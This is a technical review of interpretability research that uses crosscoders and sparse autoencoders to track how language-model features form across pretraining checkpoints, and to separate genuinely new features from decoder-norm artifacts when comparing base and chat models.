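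Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Most emergent latents were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Given that lifetime, most emergent latents must have lasted nearly as long as they could, since one that appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Lifetimes measured in checkpoints are hard to compare, though, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. A latent that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is present at nine checkpoints but for only about 6% of training, while one that lasts from step 47,000 to the end is present at eight checkpoints and for two thirds of training.

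The norms are also relative, because Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. A feature's norm can therefore fall just because the rest of the activation has grown. In a GPT-2 model they also studied, information about token position dominated the early activations. The latents present in the untrained model had lower norms at those early steps than at later ones, and they attribute this to the scaling.

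More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from their most activating text, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so timing accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings. Classifying latents with simple rules gave a clearer order in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most latents for induction, in which the model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This agrees with the order that Inaba and colleagues found by comparing populations of latents.

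### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder vectors across checkpoints. Most latents changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after this change.

If the turn is real, matching features by decoder direction would break almost every lineage at that point, but a crosscoder could follow the features through it.

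The evidence that individual features turn at a right angle is weaker than it looks in the plot. It comes from emergent latents, which mostly have small norms before step 1,000. A small decoder vector adds little to the reconstruction, so its direction may be poorly fitted. The plot also shows projections of one decoder vector onto another, and unless the vectors are first scaled to the same length, a short one will have a small projection whatever its direction. Latents with large norms on both sides of step 1,000 would be a better test.

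Ge and colleagues start every checkpoint's decoder from the same random matrix, so a latent's directions are identical across checkpoints before the crosscoder is trained. Brzozowski and Chung showed for SAEs that a shared start can create agreement by itself, so some of the similarity after step 1,000 may be left over from the initial weights. The same bias would make a sharp turn in a latent's direction less likely, at least for latents that had large norms throughout.

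Other evidence confirms that the model itself changes around this time. Without using a dictionary, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in real text. The model learned both sets of frequencies early, while its loss approached the lowest value it could reach using those frequencies alone. Stecher and colleagues, who trained their dictionaries separately, also found that directions at step 1,000 had almost no similarity to the final ones.

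Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns these statistics and then begins to form most of its features. To see how much room the features occupy, they calculated a dimensionality for each latent:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one. A latent at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two latents of equal norm that point the same way have ½ each. The total dimensionality for Pythia-160M fell before the turn and then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues conclude that the initial features are compressed to make room for the new ones.

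Features again began to form around step 1,000 when the analysis was repeated on two more training runs of Pythia-160M, on GPT-2, with different text, and with 16 checkpoints instead of 32. This date is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The repeated analyses compare only overall patterns, not the birth dates of individual latents.

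### What the decoder norm measures

To check whether decoder norms reflect the strength of features, Ge and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property along one direction in the activations. For each latent in their smallest dictionary, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the latent was active. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so the probes were generally more accurate where the norm was larger.

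This is good evidence that the norms measure something in the model, because the probes don't use the decoder. But a feature that appears once, around step 1,000, could produce a strong correlation even if the norm tracked none of its later changes. Repeating the calculation with only the checkpoints after step 2,000 would show whether the norm's smaller rises and falls also reflect changes in the model.

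The probes also test only whether a checkpoint contains enough information to predict the shared activation. Suppose a latent responds to plural nouns because late checkpoints represent them. An early checkpoint might represent only individual words, but many plurals end in "s", so its activations would still partly predict when the latent is active. Adding an average of the directions for those words would improve the reconstruction, so the early decoder would also have a positive norm. Neither result would show that the early model had a feature for plurals.

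Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a gap of this kind across layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers and set one layer's input to zero at a time. Let $S_i^{\ell}$ be the average relative change in latent *i*'s activation when layer ℓ is missing. Their measure of how widely the latent depends on the layers is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}$$

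The measure is 1 if a latent's activation depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all eight equally. In Pythia-410M, it averaged about 2. The same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7, so a latent could seem to span all the layers while its activation came mostly from one or two.

Checkpoints may not behave like layers, but a researcher could run the same test by zeroing one checkpoint's input at a time. If a latent's activation came almost entirely from late checkpoints, a large norm at an early checkpoint would be weak evidence that the early model had the feature.

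### Merging and splitting over time

A crosscoder could mistakenly merge unrelated features from different checkpoints into one latent, or split one lasting feature into several latents. The loss discourages merging, at least when the features occur on different tokens, but does little to prevent splitting.

Suppose feature A exists only at an early checkpoint and feature B only at a late one. Each has a strength of 1 and is present on 1% of tokens, with no overlap. A single latent for both would be active on 2% of tokens, and half the time the late decoder would add B where it doesn't belong. The best compromise is a decoder norm of ½ at each checkpoint, which removes half the error for each feature. Using the latent for A alone removes the same total error and halves the penalty, so merging the features has no advantage. This argument fails if A and B mostly occur on the same tokens, because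 a single latent can then represent both quite well.

Splitting a feature that has a strength of 1 at both checkpoints doesn't change the penalty. One latent with a decoder norm of 1 at each checkpoint has a penalty of 2λ whenever it is active. Two latents that respond to the same tokens, one with a decoder for the early checkpoint and the other for the late one, also have a total penalty of 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The only disadvantage of splitting is that it uses a second latent, which matters less in a large dictionary.

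Ge and colleagues observed this kind of splitting. In their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages of repeated text. Each exists for a different, unbroken stretch of training, and appears and disappears abruptly. Counting each latent separately would give three births and at least two deaths for what may be a single feature.

To see how this depended on dictionary size, Ge and colleagues searched several dictionaries for decoder vectors with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to this feature. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such latent, but the total number of latents involved grew with dictionary size. They describe splitting over time as rare and found it mostly among latents that activate often. The search would miss a split if the feature also rotated, so there may be more cases than they found.

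### When a feature changes its scope

Splitting can also happen because a latent in a basic crosscoder has to be active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, so it can't stop responding to some of them during training while continuing to respond to others. Xu and colleagues' latent for "firm", for example, seemed to stop responding to the adjective but still respond to the noun meaning a company. SAE-Track could represent this as a change in one latent because each checkpoint had its own SAE.

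Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of uses of "firm" refer to companies, and that the late model has a feature of strength 1 for those uses only. The crosscoder could represent the change in two ways:

| Solution | Latent | Early norm | Late norm | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Every "firm" | 1.0 | 0.8 | The feature weakened slightly. |
| Split | "Firm" as a company | 1.0 | 1.0 | The feature was there from the start. |
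| Split | "Firm" as an adjective | 1.0 | 0.0 | The feature disappeared. |

The split solution reconstructs both checkpoints perfectly, while the blurred one leaves 20% of the late feature's variance unexplained. Their penalties are the same, so training should favour the split if the dictionary has room for another latent. Neither solution shows that one feature became narrower, and the split wrongly suggests that the early model distinguished the two meanings.

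Ge and colleagues' cutoff relaxes the restriction a little. At checkpoints where a latent's norm is smaller, the latent needs a stronger shared activation to fire, so it can respond to fewer tokens. But those must be the tokens with the highest shared activations, and the feature must weaken as it narrows. The crosscoder would still have to blur or split a feature that became narrower and stronger, or that moved to new tokens.

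This complicates one of their results, on how Pythia-160M chooses the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents 50159 and 69636 both mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb, but 69636 does so more accurately. These two and a third latent were each the most important for the task at different points in training, and Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing some components with others. But a single component that became more accurate could look the same, because a crosscoder might need a second latent to represent the improved version.

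Removing a few tens of the identified latents consistently disrupted the model's performance on verb agreement, and keeping only those latents preserved it. This shows that the crosscoder found information the model uses, but not that each latent corresponds to a separate component.

### Reading one checkpoint at a time

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) developed a way to see how one model uses a crosscoder's latents. It studied a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The crosscoder covers the student before and after training, as well as the teacher. The student's decoder vectors were almost the same before and after training, but this couldn't show whether the two versions used the features on different tokens.

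Using only one student's encoder and leaving the other student's input empty doesn't solve the problem. The two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training mostly determines the sum of their encoders and leaves the difference close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues found that this random part was as large as the part determined by training.

In their method, called the swap readout, they put one student's activation into both student inputs and keep the teacher's input fixed. They do the same for the other student and compare the results. If *S* is the sum of the two student encoders, the difference before the activation function is

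$$S\,(x^{\text{after}} - x^{\text{before}})$$

The teacher's contribution and the undetermined difference between the encoders both cancel out, so any change in the latents must come from the student's activations.

Training changed about one in ten of the latents active on a typical token, although the overall activation rate of more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. A latent for the word "Wait" had one of the larger changes, activating 35% less often with one of the teachers. These changes would not have been visible from decoder norms alone.

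The swap readout would probably work for neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining, whose activations are similar. It is unlikely to work between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 if feature directions change as much as Ge and colleagues report, because an encoder fitted to the later directions wouldn't detect the earlier ones.

### When a latent matters to a task

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when a latent starts to affect what the model does. They used versions of about a billion parameters of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and covered two or three checkpoints. The tasks tested whether a model gives a higher probability to the right verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi".

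They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the model's activations changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The 1 billion and 4 billion token checkpoints are at about steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turn that Ge and colleagues describe.

To measure a latent's indirect effect at a checkpoint, one sets its activation to zero and sees how much the model's preference for the right verb weakens. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this for all the latents at once from gradients. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring signs:

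$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

For example, suppose removing a latent changes the preference by 1.31 at 1 billion tokens, 0.03 at 4 billion and 1.16 at 286 billion. The total is 2.50, so the scores are 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Those are the real scores of Pythia's latent for "man", though the effects in this example are invented. These are the scores of several Pythia latents:

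| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| "Man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The scores don't show how large an effect is. Effects ten times smaller would give the same scores, and so would a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another.

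A latent's activation on a given token is the same at every checkpoint, so differences in its effect must come from its decoder vectors or from the rest of the model. A latent could have a large decoder norm at a checkpoint but no effect there, because the later layers don't yet use the feature. Comparing decoder norm with effect can therefore distinguish when a feature appears from when the model first uses it.

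Bayazit and colleagues tested both measures by removing the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time. They calculated how much more each removal mattered at one checkpoint than at the other, and ranked the latents by this ratio. These are its average rank correlations with the two measures:

| Model and training tokens | Decoder norm | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
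| Pythia, 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia, 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo, 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo, 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo, 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

The high correlations for the indirect effect mainly show that the gradient estimates are accurate, since those estimates are meant to predict what happens when a latent is removed. The decoder norm wasn't designed to predict this, so its correlations are fairly good evidence that it reflects how much the model uses a latent. But it was less reliable for some tasks, and the average for Pythia's earliest pair of checkpoints includes one task where the correlation was only 0.316.

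In both Pythia and OLMo, the latents that mattered early mostly responded to particular words or endings, while more of the later ones responded to grammatical categories. New latents kept becoming important after accuracy levelled off. The crosscoder reconstructed Pythia's final checkpoint less well than the earlier ones. Using its reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.54 at 286 billion tokens, compared with 0.03 at 1 billion, so the crosscoder may miss some features that only the final model uses.

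### Latents that matter early and late

Few latents mattered in Pythia's checkpoints at both 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens but not in the one at 4 billion. Bayazit and colleagues found these latents harder to interpret than most, and many responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. The clearest were the latents for "man" and "woman".

The model may really have stopped using such a feature and later resumed. Another latent may instead have represented the feature at 4 billion tokens, as happened with Ge and colleagues' latents for repeated text. Or the feature may have remained while the later layers briefly relied on something else, in which case its decoder norm should still be large during that period.

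Their crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints provide a partial check. In the one for 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a latent for "woman" has 28% of its effect at the later checkpoint. The corresponding share in the three-checkpoint crosscoder is 15%, so both show a decline. The later recovery has less support, because none of the labelled latents in the crosscoder for 4 billion and 286 billion tokens responds to "man" or "woman". However, the labels cover only the ten most important latents at each checkpoint, so a weaker one could be missing.

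### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important latents for each of several languages in BLOOM and counted how many the languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate after 6 billion training tokens, slightly lower after 55 billion and much higher after 341 billion. They conclude that features for single languages gradually merge into features shared by several. Using separately trained SAEs, Inaba and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery in their bilingual model.

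The latents themselves give weaker support for shared grammar. At least seven latents specific to BLOOM's last checkpoint are on both the English and French lists. Two respond to punctuation and brackets, and the other five have no interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and respond to more unrelated things, so some of this overlap may be weak evidence of shared grammar.

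Shared activations also make it hard to tell when a feature became multilingual. One BLOOM latent responds to words for "boss" in several languages, including "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", and its scores are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. BLOOM may already have had a multilingual feature after 6 billion tokens, but the scores don't establish this, because the list of languages comes from the shared activation, which depends on all three checkpoints. The early model could instead have had a separate feature for each language, which the crosscoder combined into one latent. Training a probe on the first checkpoint's activations for the English word and testing it on those for the Spanish and Portuguese words would help distinguish these possibilities.

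## New features that crosscoders report by mistake

A crosscoder latent can have a large decoder norm for one model and a norm near zero for another even when both models have the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using a base model and the chatbot that its developers made from it. With the usual L1 penalty, about two thirds of the latents that seemed new in the chatbot, judging by these norms, captured something the base model already had.

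### Sorting latents by decoder norm

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens of web text and another 100 million of conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The researchers sorted the latents by comparing their two decoder norms:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

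Δ is 1 if the base norm is zero, 0 if the chat norm is zero, and ½ if the two are equal. They called a latent chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning its base norm was at most a fifth of its chat norm.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared latents, which had Δ between 0.4 and 0.6. Relatively few of the chat-only latents had a clear meaning, even though the Δ values formed three separate peaks, which made the categories look natural. The L1 loss can also produce a base norm of zero in two ways even when the base model has the feature.

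### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the base model has a weaker version of the feature, but the penalty for including it outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. Suppose a refusal feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. If the L1 penalty reduces each decoder norm by 0.3, the chat norm is 0.7 and the base norm, which can't be negative, is zero. Δ is then 1, as it would be if the base model didn't have the feature.

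The base model's version of the feature is still in the data, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction does contain the feature, but other latents supply it. This can happen when both models represent a feature along the same direction but use it on partly different text. Suppose a feature for cooking instructions is active on 80 tokens in both models, on 20 more in the chat model only, and on another 20 in the base model only, always at strength 1. Ignoring shrinkage, these two dictionaries both reconstruct it perfectly:

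| Latents, with the tokens each is active on | L1 penalty | Total activations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (80), chat-only (20), base-only (20) | 200λ | 120 |
| Chat-only (100), base-only (100) | 200λ | 200 |

The shared latent has two decoder vectors, so it adds 2λ to the penalty on each token, and both versions have the same total penalty. The version with two latents also leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. Its chat-only latent looks like a new feature, although the base model uses the same feature on 80 of the same 100 tokens.

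Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in the L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text. The pairs account for only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is common, the base model's version of the feature must usually be represented by a combination of latents or by latents that aren't base-only.

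### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's activations *f* and its chat decoder vector *d*, and find the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors *y*:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{d \cdot \sum_i f(x_i)\, y_i}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

The targets can be a model's activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, or the reconstruction error. For the error, the researchers first remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction, so a feature that the latent captures in the chat model shows up there too. They then divide the β for the base model by the β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both models. These are the ratios for the invented examples:

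| Case | Ratio for errors | Ratio for reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (complete shrinkage) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cooking (latent decoupling) | 0 | 0.8 |
| A feature only the chat model has | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The refusal example fails the first test because the base model's error still contains the feature at a quarter of its strength in the chat model. In the cooking example, the base-only latent leaves no error, but it rebuilds the feature on 80 of the chat-only latent's 100 tokens, which fails the second test.

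A ratio between 0 and 1 is ambiguous. A ratio of 0.5 might mean that the base model has the feature at half strength on every token, or at full strength on half of them. Even a truly new feature can have a ratio slightly above zero, because its direction may overlap with those of older features.

### BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty

A BatchTopK crosscoder ranks latents by activation multiplied by the sum of their decoder norms, and keeps only the highest-ranked ones in each batch. Nothing penalises the norms themselves, so training does not push small norms to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling. In the cooking example, the dictionary with two latents uses 200 activations, while the one with three uses 120.

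At about the same sparsity, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 134 chat-only latents, compared with 3,176 for L1. Minder and colleagues also compared four other pairs of models. The table counts the latents that seemed to exist only in the further-trained model, and how many of them were false, meaning that their scaling ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1, seemingly new | L1, false | BatchTopK, seemingly new | BatchTopK, false |
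|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma's chat version, 1,044 of the 3,176 L1 latents passed this test, but the number depends heavily on the cutoff. Only 201 latents in the L1 crosscoder had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 and 301 at the same cutoffs. Since it had only 134 chat-only latents, sorting by decoder norm must have missed at least 167 of those 301. So in a BatchTopK crosscoder, a base norm near zero is good evidence that a feature is new, but a larger norm is weak evidence that it is old.

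The share of false latents was highest where training had changed the model least. It may also be high in comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining, where real changes may be few.

### Effects on the chatbot's answers

The latents that pass the test also account for more of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations on 512 conversations, added what a chosen set of latents contributes in the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

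For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers used the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ. The upper half reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of the answers, and the lower half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents with a higher Δ reduced it no more than those with a lower Δ. But when they ranked the same latents by latent scaling, the higher-ranked half did nearly as well as the upper half of the BatchTopK latents.

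When all their latents were used, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of answers and by 59% over whole answers. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the other crosscoder, but its decoder norms didn't show which latents were responsible. This fits the explanation that many of its chat-only latents are false, because adding a feature that the base model's activations already contain only makes it too strong.

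The genuine latents were also easier to interpret. The L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents with low scaling ratios had descriptions about as accurate as those of the BatchTopK latents, while the ones with high ratios had less accurate descriptions. One BatchTopK latent is active when a user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Adding the direction of a latent for harmful requests to the activations made the chatbot refuse at first to explain how to make cheese.

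About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those markers brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did.

Over whole answers, the reconstruction error of both crosscoders contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as their latents did.

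### New features and new uses

A latent can pass both tests and still represent an old feature. In the cooking example, the dictionary with three latents has a chat-only latent that is active on 20 tokens. Its ratios are zero because the base model doesn't use the feature on those tokens, but it does use the feature elsewhere. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, since a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

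Comparing decoder directions can help identify an old feature used on new text, because the latent for its new uses should point the same way as the latent for its old ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, none of the 134 chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose Δ was below 0.6. This makes reuse in exactly the same direction unlikely, though a feature could have rotated as its use changed.

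### From two models to 32 checkpoints

Both problems come from the crosscoder's loss, so there is no reason to expect them only in chatbots. With 32 checkpoints, a decoder norm near zero is ambiguous at any of them. For example, if a latent first appears at the twelfth checkpoint, each of the 11 earlier norms could mean that the feature is absent, that it is too weak to survive the penalty, or that other latents represent it.

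Shrinkage would make features seem to form later than they do. Suppose a feature starts to form at step 1,000 and grows steadily to a strength of 1 at step 11,000. If an L1 penalty reduces every norm by 0.3, the feature's norm stays at zero until step 4,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* counts a feature as present once its norm passes 0.3, which wouldn't happen until step 7,000.

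Ge and colleagues' own penalty levels off for strong contributions, which should reduce shrinkage for established features. New features start weak, so the penalty could still make them seem to appear later than they do. It also still allows decoupling, because the total penalty is the same whether the decoder vectors for two checkpoints belong to one latent or to two latents with the same activations.

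Ge and colleagues' crosscoder lets each checkpoint switch a latent off separately. Minder and colleagues tried something similar with BatchTopK, choosing the active latents for each model independently. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed latent scaling did not increase.

Ordinary BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The bias could be much stronger with more checkpoints. A latent that reduces the loss by 0.1 at all 32 checkpoints lowers it by 3.2 in total, more than one that reduces it by 1.0 at each of three. Weak but lasting features could therefore displace short-lived ones.

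*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) provides some evidence of this error between models that differ a lot. It compares two model designs and concludes that the standard crosscoder objective overestimates what such models share. The crosscoder's latents also didn't form three clear peaks. Checkpoints from early and late in pretraining may differ just as much, so switching to BatchTopK could replace false births with missed ones. Artificial data would show how often each error occurs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built such data for two models by choosing in advance which features were shared and which were exclusive. The same could be done for a series of checkpoints.

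### Latent scaling when features rotate

Latent scaling tests for a feature along its direction in the later model, which works well if the direction hardly changes. In Gemma, 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions. But Ge and colleagues found that during pretraining, most directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those after it. If a feature keeps its strength but rotates by 60 degrees, β falls by half. At 90 degrees, β falls to zero, and latent scaling would wrongly confirm that the feature is new.

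One solution is to fit a new direction at each checkpoint *c* instead of using the later one:

$$v^{c} = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\, y_i^{c}}{\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

The original β measures only the part of $v^c$ that lies along *d*, while the length of $v^c$ doesn't depend on the feature's direction. The average activation should be subtracted first, or $v^c$ would include it. But $v^c$ still includes anything else that the latent's active tokens have in common. If they are all the same word, even an untrained model would give a long vector. The linear probes that Ge and colleagues trained at each checkpoint have the same strength and weakness. After step 1,000, when features rotate more slowly, using the direction from the next checkpoint might be enough.

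As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run latent scaling on pretraining checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures each latent's effect on a task in addition to decoder norms, and *Learning to Read Out*, from October 2026, still tracks the norms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which studies fine-tuning, addresses the problem more directly by using BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling.

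The existing evidence comes from five pairs of fairly small models, each compared at a middle layer after pretraining. The L1 penalty produced many false latents in all five pairs, but the behavioural tests and detailed interpretations cover only Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

Latent scaling doesn't require a crosscoder. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to find many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder. An SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations captured behaviour better still, reducing the KL divergence by 88%, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

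For pretraining, researchers could train an SAE on the final checkpoint and apply latent scaling at each earlier one. This would show when features appeared without relying on decoder norms, but it would miss any feature that disappeared before the end of training. SAEs trained on the differences between neighbouring checkpoints could capture such features, but researchers would have to match latents across 31 dictionaries.

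## Three kinds of dictionary fitted to the same output weights

*Learning to Read Out*, by He, Shen and colleagues, compares a crosscoder with separate SAEs on the same 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The researchers fitted the dictionaries to the model's output weights instead of its activations, so training the dictionaries required no text. The crosscoder used a fifth as many active latents as the separate SAEs and reconstructed the weights about as well. But its settings largely determined whether its latents seemed to appear, disappear or last.

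### From activations to weights

After its last layer, a language model turns the vector *h* for the current position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The score for token *v* is $h \cdot w_v$, where $w_v$ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. In Pythia-160M this matrix has 50,304 rows of 768 numbers.

An activation crosscoder takes in 32 activation vectors for the same piece of text, whereas the crosscoder in He et al. takes in the 32 versions of one token's row in the output weight matrix. They first subtract the average row at each checkpoint and rescale the result, because otherwise growth of the whole matrix would look like growth of every latent. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) had already fitted an SAE to the rows of a single model, and the crosscoder extends this to a series of checkpoints.

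### A separate gate at each checkpoint

He and colleagues use the gate from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, so a latent is active for a token at a given checkpoint only if its shared activation times its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. That product is the length of the latent's contribution to the row. If the gate compared the shared activation alone with the threshold, the latent would be active for a given token at all 32 checkpoints or at none, because that activation is the same at every checkpoint.

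Suppose, with invented figures, that a latent has shared activations of 0.5 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for "hat", and that the threshold is 0.1. As its decoder norm grows during training, the two gates let different tokens through:

| Decoder norm | Gate on the contribution | Gate on the shared activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | "dog", "cat" |
| 0.3 | "dog" | "dog", "cat" |
| 1.0 | "dog", "cat" | "dog", "cat" |

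The latent appears gradually and keeps its index with the first gate, but with the second it counts as active from the start, and only its small norm suggests that the feature is weak.

The contribution is also a better quantity to test because it stays the same if a latent's activations shrink and its decoder vectors grow to compensate. If the test used only the shared activation, this rescaling could push it below its threshold.

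### Reconstruction, density and parameters

These are the results for Pythia-160M. The first three rows use dictionaries of the same width, and the last shows the larger crosscoder that He and colleagues chose for their main analysis:

| Dictionary | Latents | Parameters | Explained variance | Active latents per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 403 million | 77.6% | 204 (2.5%) |
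| 32 separate SAEs | 8,192 each | 12.6 million each | 72.9–82.4% | 925–1,150 (11–14%) |
| One SAE for the final checkpoint | 8,192 | 12.6 million | 79.3% at that checkpoint | 1,088 (13%) |
| One larger crosscoder | 24,576 | 1.21 billion | 92.0% | 287 (1.2%) |

The dictionary release, *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, lists a score for each of the 32 SAEs. The scores average 77.4%, almost exactly the crosscoder's figure. The SAEs have 12.6 million parameters each, or 403 million in total, the same as the crosscoder. Sharing the latents therefore added no parameters compared with separate SAEs of the same width, and it gave each latent the same index at every checkpoint. The SAE for the final checkpoint is far smaller than the crosscoder but fails on the early checkpoints.

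The difference in density is less impressive than it looks, because the separate SAEs are a weak baseline. Each row has only 768 numbers, so any 768 linearly independent directions can reconstruct it perfectly. The separate SAEs use about 1,000 active latents and still leave a fifth of the variance unexplained, so their descriptions of the rows are not sparse.

Poor tuning may be part of the reason. He and colleagues trained the separate SAEs for 100 passes through the rows, compared with 300 for the crosscoder, and reused the crosscoder's sparsity weight of 0.3. That weight can work badly for other types of dictionary. In the release, a gated dictionary trained with it had only 12 active latents per row and explained 21% of the variance. Lowering the weight to 0.05 raised these figures to 654 and 83%.

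The two kinds of SAE for the final checkpoint show the same pattern. They have the same width and were trained on the same data for the same number of passes, but their penalty settings differ. The SAE from the series of 32 explains more variance (82.4% against 79.3%) with fewer active latents (924 against 1,088). A fair comparison would tune each method separately and compare them at the same density.

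Reconstruction also provides little information about features here. At step 0 the weights are random, yet the SAE for that checkpoint explains 72.9% of their variance. The score is the same at all nine checkpoints up to step 128, because the rows have barely changed by then. These nine make up more than a quarter of the series, so much of what the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct is also nearly random weights.

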